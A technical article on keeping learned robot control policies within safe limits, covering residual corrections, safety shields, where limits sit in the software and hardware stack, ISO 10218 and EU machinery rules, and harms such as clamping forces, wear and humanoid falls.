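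Engineers can also switch the correction on only near the goal, where the base controller usually needs help. With a gain of 1 per second, a 0.02 m/s correction applied only during the last second moves the hand at most 1.3 cm off its path. This approach needs a reliable estimate of the goal's position. If the camera's estimate of a socket's position is off by 3 cm and the correction works only within 2 cm of that estimate, the policy cannot act at the true socket.

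### Correcting only some directions

Another option is to let the policy correct only some components of the command. Haldar, Pari and colleagues did this in *Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023) on three real robots: an arm, a four-fingered hand and a mobile robot with a gripper. For each of nine tasks, they recorded at most a minute of demonstrations and built a simple base policy from them. For the hand and the mobile robot, this base policy replayed the recorded actions. They then trained a residual policy through up to 20 minutes of practice, with a reward for making the camera images resemble the demonstration.

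The average success rate was 93% in tests where the object or the robot started in a new position. On key insertion, the base policies succeeded in three of ten trials and the corrected policy in eight.

One study compared corrections along one axis, three axes, and three axes plus rotation for flipping a bagel in a frying pan with a spatula. Learning was fastest with corrections along one axis. The command then matches the base policy's exactly in every other direction, which is a firmer guarantee than a small bound on every component. But the corrected axis was z, which is normally vertical, and a spatula presses into the pan in that direction.

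Haldar and colleagues argue that the restriction also makes learning safer. Their evidence is photographs of the robot hand under a different method, which explored in every direction and drove the fingers into each other. They do not count collisions with and without the restriction.

The restriction did not protect performance at the start of training. On the bagel task, untrained corrections reduced the base policy's success rate to zero. The researchers tried to prevent this by pulling the corrections towards zero whenever the base policy seemed to be doing better. That made the corrections too small to be useful, and final success fell from nine trials in ten to four in ten. For picking up a banknote, it fell from eight in ten to four in ten.

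They also found that the residual policy needs the base policy's action as an input. Without it, success on the banknote task dropped to one in ten. Yuan and colleagues instead found that using the observation alone usually worked better. The difference may come from the replayed base policy, whose next action depends on elapsed time, so a network given only the camera image cannot determine which action it is correcting.

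### Weighting by confidence

A fixed bound gives the policy the same authority in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, drop the sum and take a weighted average instead:

a = w·a_policy + (1 − w)·a_base, with w = σ_base² / (σ_base² + σ_policy²)

Each σ is a standard deviation that measures how uncertain a command is. The policy's uncertainty is estimated by training ten policies, and disagreement among them is treated as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. The engineer sets a minimum for the base controller's uncertainty. If σ_base is 0.5 and σ_policy is 1, the policy gets 20% of the weight. If σ_policy then falls to 0.25, the policy gets 80%.

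The policies, trained in simulation, ran on two real robots without further training. A wheeled robot drove two routes through a cluttered office, and a Franka arm reached for points while keeping its joints in a posture with high manipulability, a score for how freely the hand can move in any direction.

| Test | Base alone | Policy alone | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office route 1 | 274 s | collided | 135 s |
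| Office route 2 | 277 s | collided | 117 s |
| Arm: targets reached | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |
| Arm: average manipulability | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.084 |

The most direct evidence on residual learning comes from one of Rana and colleagues' simulated navigation experiments. The base controller steered away from obstacles. A robot that learned with the weighted average had no collisions during training, while one that learned an ordinary added correction to the same controller collided several times. A cautious base controller does not keep the robot safe if the policy can add a correction towards the obstacle. The comparison used one fixed start and goal. It also does not show how a small bound would have performed, because the residual method was based on Johannink and colleagues' version, which has no stated bound.

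The weighting depends on a good choice of σ_base. Values of 0.5 to 1 worked best in the navigation task. With lower values the base controller dominated and the policy failed to learn, and with higher values it had too little influence to help. Safety also depends on the quality of the base controller. The policy could still learn from one that headed straight for the goal and ignored obstacles, but Rana and colleagues consider that controller unsuitable for training on a real robot because it tends to crash.

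If the base controller steers left around a post and the policy steers right with equal confidence, averaging their actions sends the robot straight into the post. Early in training, the ten policies all happened to output values close to zero, and this agreement made the estimated uncertainty too low when the policies were least reliable. The tests covered only free motion, not contact.

### When the base is a learned policy

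Bounding the correction does not limit the base controller's own commands. This matters little for a proportional controller that an engineer can analyse, but more for a large pretrained policy, which can command a wrong movement in a scene unlike its training data. If such a policy mistakenly moves the hand 5 cm towards a shelf and the correction is at most 5 mm, at least 4.5 cm of the mistake remains. Limits on speed, position and force therefore have to apply to the sum of the base command and the correction.

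A learned base policy also makes it harder to predict where a correction leads. Yuan and colleagues explain that imitation policies fail largely because small errors accumulate until the robot reaches a state the demonstrations never covered. Under the same bound, corrections of equal size can either bring the robot back to familiar states or take it away from them.

Their results suggest that a better base policy needs less correction. For turning a tap, they bounded the correction at 0.2 for a base policy that succeeded 41% of the time and at 0.1 for one that succeeded 55%. They also judged from videos that the corrected policies kept the smooth motion of the base policies. All of these experiments were in simulation. Schaffer and colleagues plan to apply small corrections to a pretrained policy on an industrial arm, which could test the idea on hardware.

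### A shield that stepped in 70% of the time

Some researchers add a second safeguard that checks the effect of the correction and not only its size. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, start from an adaptive controller, which tracks a path while updating its estimates of quantities such as the arm's load. A residual policy adds a bounded torque. A filter, or shield, then changes the torque if it would break a stability condition:

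dV/dt ≤ −rV

V is a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves like stored energy: it is zero when the arm is on target and positive otherwise. If V always shrinks at the rate r or faster, the arm converges to its path. For a given state, the condition reduces to a single inequality on the torque vector τ, b·τ ≤ c, and the nearest torque that satisfies it is

τ_safe = τ − b · max(0, b·τ − c) / ‖b‖²

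For example, if b is (1, 0) and c is 2, the shield changes torques of (5, 1) newton-metres to (2, 1). This is quick to compute because the software does not have to run an optimisation on every tick.

The guarantee requires a bound on the worst error of the learned model that the shield uses to predict the arm's motion, but training measures only the model's average error. In states where b is zero, no torque can affect V, so the shield has a solution only if the arm's natural motion is already reducing V.

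Tracking error on a simulated two-joint arm fell by 41% with ordinary friction and by 24% with stronger friction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini credit most of the gain to the learned function V and not to the correction.

A second paper by Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, reports a less encouraging result on a larger system. In its study of a seven-jointed arm, the shield's intervention rate reached about 70%, even though the policy's corrections were small. Overriding the policy that often can also cause action aliasing.

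They blame the training method, which set the policy and the shield against each other, and offer a proof that interventions disappear once training is complete. But the proof assumes that the trained policy satisfies the stability condition, and does not show that training on a seven-joint arm would produce such a policy.

In their new design, the policy no longer adds a torque. It reads a short history of the arm's motion and sets the gains of a conventional tracking controller and the weights of a friction-compensation term, all within fixed ranges. Whatever the policy outputs, the arm still runs a controller that steers it towards its path. The shield remains as a backup because a controller can become unstable when its gains change, as can happen with variable stiffness.

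The tests used a simulated two-jointed arm whose friction depended on its recent motion. When the friction had a short or medium memory, a simple network cut tracking error by 12 and 19 percentage points more than a deeper one. With the longest memory, the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs diverged or produced a policy that did not respond to the load. Both networks set gains, so the comparison does not show whether setting gains is safer than adding a bounded torque. It also does not show whether the new design lowers the intervention rate on a seven-jointed arm.

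### What a small correction cannot repair

If the base controller is proportional with gain k, a correction bounded by b can push the hand at most b/k off target, and the largest error it can repair is also b/k. Suppose the gain is 1 per second, the bound is 0.02 m/s, and the socket is 3 cm from where the base controller expects it. The policy can move the hand only 2 cm towards the socket, so the hand stops 1 cm short however long the policy trains. He and Deng's policy, limited to shifts of 0.5 mm, has the same problem with a hole that is 1 mm out of place.

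If the base controller also sums its error over time, as many industrial controllers do, it gradually cancels even a small constant correction, just as it would a constant disturbance. The policy then cannot hold the hand at a new position unless it moves the controller's target instead.

A poor base controller limits the result even when large corrections are allowed. In Rana and colleagues' simulated reaching task, the base controller did not account for the arm's posture. Adding a correction improved on its score by 110%, while the weighted average improved on it by 282%. The gap was much smaller on the navigation task, where the added correction gained 95% and the weighted average 116%. Rana and colleagues suspect that an added correction cannot easily express the large changes that a poor controller needs.

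A bounded correction suits tasks like connector insertion, where the base controller is off by a millimetre and the robot can safely stray by several. An engineer can measure the base controller's errors before training and set the bound just large enough to cover them. If the errors exceed the distance the robot can safely stray, the engineer has to improve the base controller, because a bound large enough to correct them would also allow unsafe movements.

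## Should limits be enforced in the policy software, the controller, the firmware or the hardware?

Most robots need limits in several of these layers. Layers closer to the motors are harder to bypass but have less information about the task, and the hardware has almost none. Limits that protect people belong in safety functions, which manufacturers build and rate to a stated reliability. Limits that protect a connector pin usually belong in the real-time controller, and limits in the policy's own code mainly help training run smoothly.

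| Layer | Information available | Typical reaction time | Who can change it | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wrapper | Camera images, stage of the task, the policy's action | 20 to 100 ms | Anyone who edits the training code | Its own crash |
| Real-time controller | Joint angles, setpoint, estimated force | 1 to 2 ms | The laboratory's engineers | A program that commands the motors directly |
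| Vendor firmware | Joint angles, speeds and torques | About 1 ms | The manufacturer, though users can adjust some thresholds | A light push that breaks a fragile part |
| Rated safety controller | Monitored position and speed, sometimes force | Varies by robot | An authorised person | Damage to objects at speeds that are safe for people |
| Motor current limit | Motor current | Under 1 ms | Usually the manufacturer | A fast impact that needs little torque |
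| Clutch or mechanical stop | None | As soon as it is loaded | Someone with tools | Anything below its torque or within its range |
| Emergency stop | Whatever a person notices | About a second | Someone who rewires it | Anything faster than that person |

### How policy wrappers fail

A policy wrapper is code that checks or alters the policy's actions before they reach the robot's controller. It can use the same camera images as the policy, so it can apply rules such as slowing down within 2 cm of a socket. But it acts only once per decision, so at ten decisions a second, a hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels 2.5 cm between checks.

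Researchers also edit this code often, and a bound declared in one place may never be applied to the command. One user of MATLAB's Reinforcement Learning Toolbox declared upper limits of 5, 5 and 1 for three actions, then trained with PPO. The simulated environment received actions such as 1,608, −1,463 and −598. Umeshraja explained in a 2025 answer on the MathWorks forum (*How to set boundaries for action in reinforcement leaning?*) that the toolbox treats these bounds only as metadata for PPO, but clips actions automatically for DDPG, TD3 and SAC. An engineer who switches from SAC to PPO therefore removes the limit without changing the line that declares it. Explicitly clipping the command just before it leaves the wrapper fixes this.

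A different problem can arise in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation, where a wrapper that clips actions to a task's allowed range has no effect if that range is infinite. In *Why are the action spaces infinite?*, a user asked why a walking task for the Unitree Go2 accepted any action from minus infinity to infinity, although the robot's motors have finite strength. The reply only directed the user to another forum.

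A wrapper that rescales actions from between −1 and 1 to an infinite range can subtract infinity from infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with any limit gives "false", so a rule that stops the robot if the command is above 5 or below −5 lets NaN through, while a rule that sends the command only if it is between −5 and 5 blocks it.

Some frameworks leave the limits entirely to the user. UniROS, which connects learning algorithms to simulated and real robots, imposes no safety bounds on actions, according to its *Known limitations*. The user is responsible for joint limits, collision checks and a reachable emergency stop. UniROS's 103 automated tests replace the robot software with stand-ins, so passing them doesn't show that a limit works on a real arm.

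### The real-time controller

Reference clipping belongs in the controller because the controller reads the joint angles on every tick. However, it usually receives no camera images, so it can apply different force limits to a table and a glass only if the wrapper sends those limits.

The controller is often the laboratory's own code, running on the same computer as the policy. If that computer stalls, both stop working. If both read their limits from the same settings file, one wrong number in that file makes the limit wrong in both. The controller also can't protect the robot from commands that bypass it.

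### From a Franka command to a Franka stop

The Franka arm is one example of dividing work among the layers below the laboratory's controller. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Documentation*, users of recent software versions must activate the research interface before an outside program can control the arm. The program then sends commands through libfranka, the manufacturer's library, which runs on the user's computer.

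The library has an optional low-pass filter and an optional rate limiter, which alter commands to fit the arm's limits. The limiter is off by default for torque commands. In *Class Robot*, a reference page for the library, Franka Robotics warns that the limiter "could distort your motion". The company also cautions that commands that aren't smooth can trigger errors or even make the robot unstable, so leaving the limiter off has a risk too.

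Users can also change the limiter's settings, so a limit in the manufacturer's library is still under the laboratory's control. Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* suggests top speeds of 1 radian per second for the second joint and 3 for the fifth, within a reduced range of joint angles. The limiter uses these values unless users define their own.

The robot itself then checks commands against two kinds of condition. If a command breaks a recommended condition, the robot adjusts the motion and continues. If a command breaks a necessary condition, for example by starting a joint path far from the arm's actual position, Franka Robotics states that the robot aborts the motion immediately.

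Adjusting a command keeps the robot moving, but the motion no longer matches the policy's command, and the training software may not record the change. An abort is easy to notice, but it ends the attempt.

The arm also estimates external forces, and it only reports those that pass the contact threshold but makes a reflex stop when they pass the collision threshold. The outside program can set both thresholds, so a laboratory that raises them to insert a stiff connector also weakens protection everywhere else in the workspace. A training script can clear the error after a reflex stop and try again, so the arm may hit the same obstacle many times.

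None of this makes an abort a rated safety function. Before relying on a stop to protect a person, an engineer needs to check that the robot's safety documentation, not just its programming manual, lists the stop and states its reliability.

Many industrial arms have a separate safety controller that monitors quantities such as joint position and speed, often through two independent channels. It stops the robot if a value exceeds its limit or the channels disagree. Changes to the training code do not affect it. But it has no information about the cable in the gripper, and a speed that is acceptable near people may still break the cable.

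### Current limits, clutches and stops

The motor drive, which sits below the firmware's motion checks, can cap the current. This limits the motor's torque whatever the software above it commands, but like torque clipping, it can leave too little torque to brake a falling load.

A slip clutch limits torque mechanically, so it works even when every computer has failed. With the clutch set to 30 newton-metres, a robot hand half a metre from the joint can press with up to 60 newtons, but parts of the arm closer to the joint can press harder.

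A clutch can also soften an impact, because once it slips, the hand no longer carries the full inertia of the spinning motor. For example, a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox acts like an extra 4 kg at a hand half a metre from the joint. However, if the only position sensor is on the motor's side of the clutch, slipping can leave the joint at a different angle from the one the software calculates.

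Mechanical stops keep a joint from turning past a fixed angle. They need no software or power, but an arm moving at full speed hits them hard, so engineers normally set a software limit some distance before the stop.

The emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem. If that takes a second, a robot hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm before the person presses the button. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Cutting the power can also create a hazard, because the robot may drop what it is holding and a legged robot may fall.

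### A unit error in the wrapper

Suppose a policy asks for a 5 mm step, and the wrapper passes the number 5 to a controller that expects metres. The wrapper's check accepts the value because it also uses millimetres. If the controller clips the reference at 5 mm and has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, it limits the spring force to 5 N, although the hand still moves towards a target it can never reach. Without clipping, the controller calculates a force of 5,000 N.

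That would make a Franka arm's torque command jump by far more than the permitted 1 newton-metre per tick, so the arm should abort. If the program sends positions directly, a starting point 5 m away should also trigger an abort, as Franka Robotics describes for joint paths.

But the library's rate limiter, which is meant to keep motion smooth, can hide the mistake by turning the jump into a ramp that the arm accepts. This removes the warning that something is badly wrong. For example, if a joint carrying 5 kg half a metre from its axis starts from rest and its torque rises by 1 newton-metre per tick, the hand reaches 1 m/s after 71 milliseconds, having moved only 2.4 cm. A speed limit further down the stack may then stop the arm, but at a braking rate of 2.5 m/s² the hand travels another 20 cm first.

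Smaller mistakes can pass through every layer. If the wrapper calculates step sizes for 20 decisions a second but the policy makes 50, an intended speed of 0.1 m/s becomes 0.25 m/s. This is an ordinary speed for an arm, so neither the firmware nor a speed monitor set to 0.25 m/s would stop it. An impact would have 2.5 times the force the engineer planned for. Only a check that compares the measured speed with the intended one would find the error.

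### A frozen policy process

If the policy's process freezes while the controller keeps running, the result depends on whether the last action specified a position or a velocity. With a position action, the hand moves to the setpoint and stays there, or keeps pressing against a surface if the setpoint lies inside it. With a velocity action, the hand keeps moving, and at 0.25 m/s it covers half a metre in two seconds.

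The Franka arm's check for missing commands doesn't help in this case, because the controller still sends a command every millisecond. If the whole computer freezes, the commands stop and the arm ends the control loop after 20 missed commands, or 20 milliseconds.

The remedy is a watchdog, a timer in the controller that stops the motion when no new action arrives. With a time limit of 0.2 seconds, a hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels 5 cm before the watchdog acts and a little over 1 cm while braking. The watchdog has to run outside the policy's process so that it keeps working if that process freezes.

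Killing the policy can have the same effect as freezing it. UniROS notes that pressing Ctrl+C ends the processes the training script started but not a robot driver running in another terminal, which the user has to stop separately.

Recovery is also risky because a process that resumes may act on an old camera image. The European Union requires that neither losing nor restoring communication creates a hazard, and it specifically mentions unexpected starts. After a time-out, the controller should therefore discard old actions and wait for a deliberate restart.

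### A bypassed controller

A calibration script that sends joint torques straight to a Franka arm bypasses the wrapper, the workspace box, the reference clip and the watchdog. Franka Robotics lists this as one of the arm's five standard control modes, and it requires no modification of the robot. The arm's own limits still apply, along with whatever collision thresholds the last program set. Those limits allow the hand to press with about 170 N, as calculated earlier for a hand half a metre from the joint.

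Many robots have a rule called single point of control, which prevents two control stations from commanding the robot at the same time. The rule does not check whether the station in charge is running the right program.

A laboratory can make the controller harder to bypass by running it on a separate computer and connecting the robot only to that computer. The policy then has to send its actions through the controller. A researcher can still move the cable, but is unlikely to do so by accident.

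### What ISO 10218 asks of a safety function

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published a full revision in February 2025, which absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Part 1 covers the robot, while ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot together with its gripper, workpieces and surroundings. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* includes laboratories as industrial environments but excludes consumer robots and service robots in places open to the public.

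A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Engineers give each safety function a performance level (PL) from a to e, based on how likely it is to fail dangerously in an hour of operation. PL b means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and PL d means less than one per million hours.

The 2011 edition required PL d for the robot's safety functions in general. The new edition relaxes this for the weakest robots. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, who worked from the final draft, a Class I robot must meet three conditions:

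- **Mass.** The moving parts weigh at most 10 kg.
- **Speed.** The tool can move at no more than 250 mm/s.
- **Force.** The arm can press with no more than 50 N, a force below the onset of pain for every part of the body in the study behind the limit.

Safety functions on a Class I robot need only PL b. All other robots are Class II, and their safety functions need PL d or an equivalent rating, with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation.

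The Class I limits apply to what the arm can physically do before any robot limit or safety function restricts it. Clipping a strong arm's speed to 250 mm/s, in the wrapper or even in a rated safety controller, doesn't make it Class I. An arm that can press with 170 N fails the force condition no matter how little force its policy uses.

For the complete robot application, the standard assigns a default level to each safety function. A table in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, which safeguards such as light curtains trigger. Monitoring reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) also needs PL d. Designers can choose another level if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these levels as informative (guidance), but IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, lists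 it as normative (binding), so designers should check the standard itself.

When safety functions depend on each other, the least reliable one limits the combination. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a stop that needs both a robot function rated PL b and a gripper function rated PL c. Without more detailed failure data, this combination can reach only PL b. By the same reasoning, a rated stop that relies on a message from an unrated wrapper cannot be trusted more than the wrapper.

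### Why a research wrapper does not qualify

A wrapper may act as a safety function, for example by stopping the arm when a camera detects a person, but it lacks the evidence that the ISO standard requires. The standard has separate clauses on safety functions' performance, fault detection, parameter setting, and verification and validation. A typical research wrapper has no calculated failure rate, runs on an ordinary computer and changes whenever someone updates the code.

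Testing alone cannot show that a safety function is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once per million hours, an engineer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years. A hundred successful trials provide almost no evidence of a failure rate that low. Safety engineers therefore rely on redundant channels, self-tests and failure data for each component.

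This is a reason not to depend on a wrapper to protect people, but a wrapper is still worth including because even a check that fails once in a thousand hours can prevent damage to many connector pins.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September 2026, made both parts of the revised ISO 10218 harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive of 2006. Authorities presume that a robot built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The Commission will repeal the directive's list of harmonised standards that day, so the presumption under the new regulation will need a new listing.

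The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and European Union rules explicitly extend this to the machine's learning phase. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". A range of actions that widens during training can satisfy these requirements if it stays inside a fixed outer limit that the learning software cannot access.

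Systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour are treated most strictly and must be assessed by a third party, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. But Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms. It is therefore debatable whether the term covers a network that learned during development but no longer changes once the robot is in use.

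The design of the layers affects which rules apply. A learned network that determines when the arm must stop for a person performs a safety function and may need outside assessment. If a conventional speed monitor protects people and the policy only moves parts, the policy performs no safety function, so keeping the policy separate from safety functions is simpler both legally and technically.

An amendment in force since July 2026 moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). In a memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the UK government says it expects few current machines to meet the high-risk threshold, because AI used only for automation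 or better performance does not count.

Machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories is exempt from the regulation. An arm that a laboratory buys from a catalogue may not qualify, since its manufacturer did not design it specially for research.

### Stops that interrupt learning

Lower layers usually protect the robot by stopping it, and frequent stops slow training. If an abort takes 30 seconds to clear, 40 aborts add 20 minutes, which is as long as Luo and colleagues needed to train their connector policy. Stops can also cause the failures they are meant to prevent. In Bohlinger and colleagues' tests, the joint-limit safety stop contributed to a walking robot's falls.

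Aborts also affect the training data. If the software records an abort as an ordinary end of the attempt, the policy may learn to trigger one early to avoid losing reward, as it could with an energy tank. If the software discards aborted attempts, the policy never learns what caused them.

Engineers can avoid most of these interruptions by giving the upper layers tighter limits. For a connector task, the wrapper might limit the commanded speed to 0.1 m/s, the controller might enforce a limit of 0.15 m/s, and a rated monitor might stop the arm at 0.25 m/s. The controller's clip could limit steady pressing force to 5 N, with the firmware's collision threshold set at 30 N. In normal training, the policy then reaches only the limits that alter its command and let it continue. The gaps between limits must allow for overshoot and sensor noise, or ordinary motion will trigger the outer stops.

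With this arrangement, a stop in a lower layer usually means that a layer above it has failed. Many training scripts clear the error automatically and continue, so nobody investigates the failure. It is better to pause training after such a stop until someone has compared the policy's action, the controller's setpoint and the command the robot received. The software has to log all three, because when a clip, a filter and a rate limiter run in series, the final command may not show which of them changed it.

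## What harm can a robot do while obeying every limit?

A robot can injure someone, break an object or wear itself out without exceeding any limit on its commands, speed or force. The harm also depends on what the robot touches or holds, how long or how often it does so, and whether it can stay upright when it stops. These hazards need other safeguards, such as a camera that recognises a face, a minimum distance from people, or a regular check for worn parts.

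### How much force can a person take?

A 5 N push does nothing to a table but can injure an eye or crack thin glass. For people, the usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with humans. It sets a maximum force for each part of the body, based largely on the point at which pressure begins to hurt. It distinguishes clamping, where the robot traps someone against a solid object, from brief impacts, where the person can recoil. These are some of its values:

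| Part of the body | Clamping (N) | Brief impact (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | none given |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 |

The face has no impact value because engineers are supposed to prevent a moving robot from hitting the head at all. They are also supposed to prevent contact with the eyes, ears and throat wherever practicable.

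The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 puts the contact limits in an annex that is only guidance, while the annex on separation distances is binding. A revision can change individual figures, so engineers should take their values from the current annex.

Most of the force limits in the research described earlier are between 5 and 50 N, below every value in the table. But the actual force can exceed the software limit. The peg-inserting policy of Nguyen, Kim and Lee reached 73.9 N, more than the table's value for the face, while all its actions stayed in range. The Franka arm's own torque limits would let it clamp a person's hand with about 170 N.

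Force does more damage when it acts on a smaller area, so the specification also limits pressure, to between 110 and 300 N/cm² depending on the part of the body. A 5 N push through a flat 1 cm² fingertip produces 5 N/cm². The same push through the 1 mm² tip of a metal probe produces 500 N/cm², which exceeds every pressure limit even though a 5 N reference clip is working as intended.

Whether the person can move away matters as much as the robot's speed. The specification models a human hand as a 0.6 kg mass on a spring of 75,000 N/m. If 5 kg of robot hits a free hand at 1 m/s, the impact formula gives a peak force of about 200 N, within the 280 N limit, because the light hand gives way. If the hand is resting on a table and can't move, the peak is about 610 N. A speed limit that is safe in open space may therefore be dangerous near a table edge or a shelf. Engineers can address this by removing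 gaps that could trap a hand and rounding the gripper's edges.

These limits are also meant for workplaces. According to ISO, the ISO 10218 series covers places where only working adults are allowed near the robot, so the limits don't establish what is safe for a child at home.

### What is the robot holding?

ISO contrasts two payloads, a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues. An arm could carry both at the same speed and under the same force limit, but only the bolt can burn someone. This is one reason ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in its standard. Only a complete application, including the workpieces and task program, can qualify as collaborative.

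That is manageable in a factory, where an engineer can list everything the robot will handle. It is much harder for a general-purpose policy that might pick up a sponge, then a kitchen knife. Moving a sponge past someone's arm at 0.1 m/s is harmless, but the same movement with a knife can cut.

A safety stop can cause harm if the robot is carrying a hot drink. Braking at 2.5 m/s² tilts the surface of the liquid by about 14 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises about 1 cm on one side, and sloshing can raise it further. A cup filled to within 1 cm of the rim may therefore spill on the person the robot stopped to protect. Limiting acceleration in normal motion doesn't prevent this if the robot brakes harder in an emergency.

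Perception can supply the missing information. A camera can identify the knife, and the software can then apply a task rule, such as keeping the blade pointed away from people or waiting until nobody is within reach. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to press a painted surface, which software must translate into a region and a force limit before the robot can follow it.

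The protection can now fail if the robot misidentifies the object. When the robot can't identify an object, a sensible default is to treat it as sharp and hot, although this slows the robot down. For known hazards such as molten metal, keeping people out of reach is more dependable than recognition.

Some harmful actions involve no dangerous contact. A robot can stay within its force, speed and workspace limits while putting a towel on a hot stove or parking in front of a fire exit. Only a task rule can prevent such actions, and someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

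### Damage that builds up

Most action limits apply at a single moment, so they can miss damage that accumulates. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the size of the force, how fast it changes and its impulse, which is force added up over time. Pressing with 5 N for a minute gives an impulse of 300 newton-seconds. Stopping a 5 kg hand that arrives at 0.25 m/s takes only 1.25 newton-seconds, though the peak force may reach 125 N. A limit on peak force alone can therefore allow the long push, and a limit on impulse alone can allow the impact.

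A long push can cause damage because plastic slowly deforms under a constant load and glued joints can creep apart. It is more serious if the robot has trapped someone's finger. A timer can end any contact that lasts longer than the task needs, but it should make the robot back away, because locking the joints would keep the finger trapped.

Small impacts also add up. A robot that taps a fixture once a second makes 28,800 contacts in an eight-hour shift, and metal can crack from repeated loads far below the load that would break it at once. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Action limits might reduce each mistake to a harmless knock, but the robot and its surroundings would still take 100 knocks a day.

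Wear on the robot also depends strongly on load. Under the standard formula, a ball bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so a 26% higher load halves it. A trained policy that spends most of its time at its torque limit can therefore wear out a joint much sooner than one would expect from the limit alone.

Heat is easy to miss in short tests. Suppose a motor turns 30 W into heat while it holds an arm against a surface, and its temperature eventually rises by 2 degrees for each watt. In a 25 °C room, it eventually reaches 85 °C, hot enough to burn skin if the heat reaches the outer shell. If 63% of that rise takes 15 minutes, the motor is only about 4 degrees warmer after a one-minute trial. The torque and current stay the same throughout, so limits on them that allow the first minute also allow the fiftieth.

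Temperature sensors and contact counters can catch some of this, but engineers also need to inspect the machine. Wear can also undermine other protections. For instance, a robot with a worn brake needs more room to stop than the workspace limit allows for.

### When stopping means falling

Stopping a robot can itself be risky. An arm bolted to a table can usually lock its brakes and stay where it is, but a standing two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joint torques to balance, so cutting power can make it fall.

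The robot's weight makes those risks serious. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid, uniform pole, the fall would release about 1,100 joules and its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s. These figures are rough because a real robot bends at the knees and hips. A 5 kg hand moving at 0.25 m/s carries only 0.16 joules, and limits on hand speed or contact force do not account for the energy of a fall.

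There is little time to react, either. Once the pole starts to topple, its lean doubles about every quarter of a second.

### How Agility's new humanoid behaves near people

Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, reports that the company designed Digit 5 to work near people without barriers. The robot detects people with sensors and AI algorithms, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves.

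*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility as saying that the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

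Sitting is a sensible response because a seated robot is lower and shouldn't need to balance. But the robot has to sit down under control, which takes power and time. Suppose it needs 0.2 seconds to detect someone and two seconds to sit. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time. If the robot could also fall 1.8 m towards them, it has to start reacting when they are 5.3 m away. A robot that sat whenever anyone came that close would get little done in a busy warehouse, which may be why Agility gave Digit 5 several responses.

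This describes the design but doesn't show how well it works. The Bloomberg report gives no stopping distance, detection rate or contact force, and it says legged humanoids are less predictable and pose a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled robots. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customer sites, but if most of those hours came from earlier models behind barriers, they are little evidence of how safely its robots can share space with people.

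The protection also depends on software that recognises people. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, and the Machinery Regulation there may require an outside assessment of that software.

### Standards for robots that have to balance

ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. It was a working draft in 2025. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, including ways to handle hardware failures and falls, and fewer dealt with standards.

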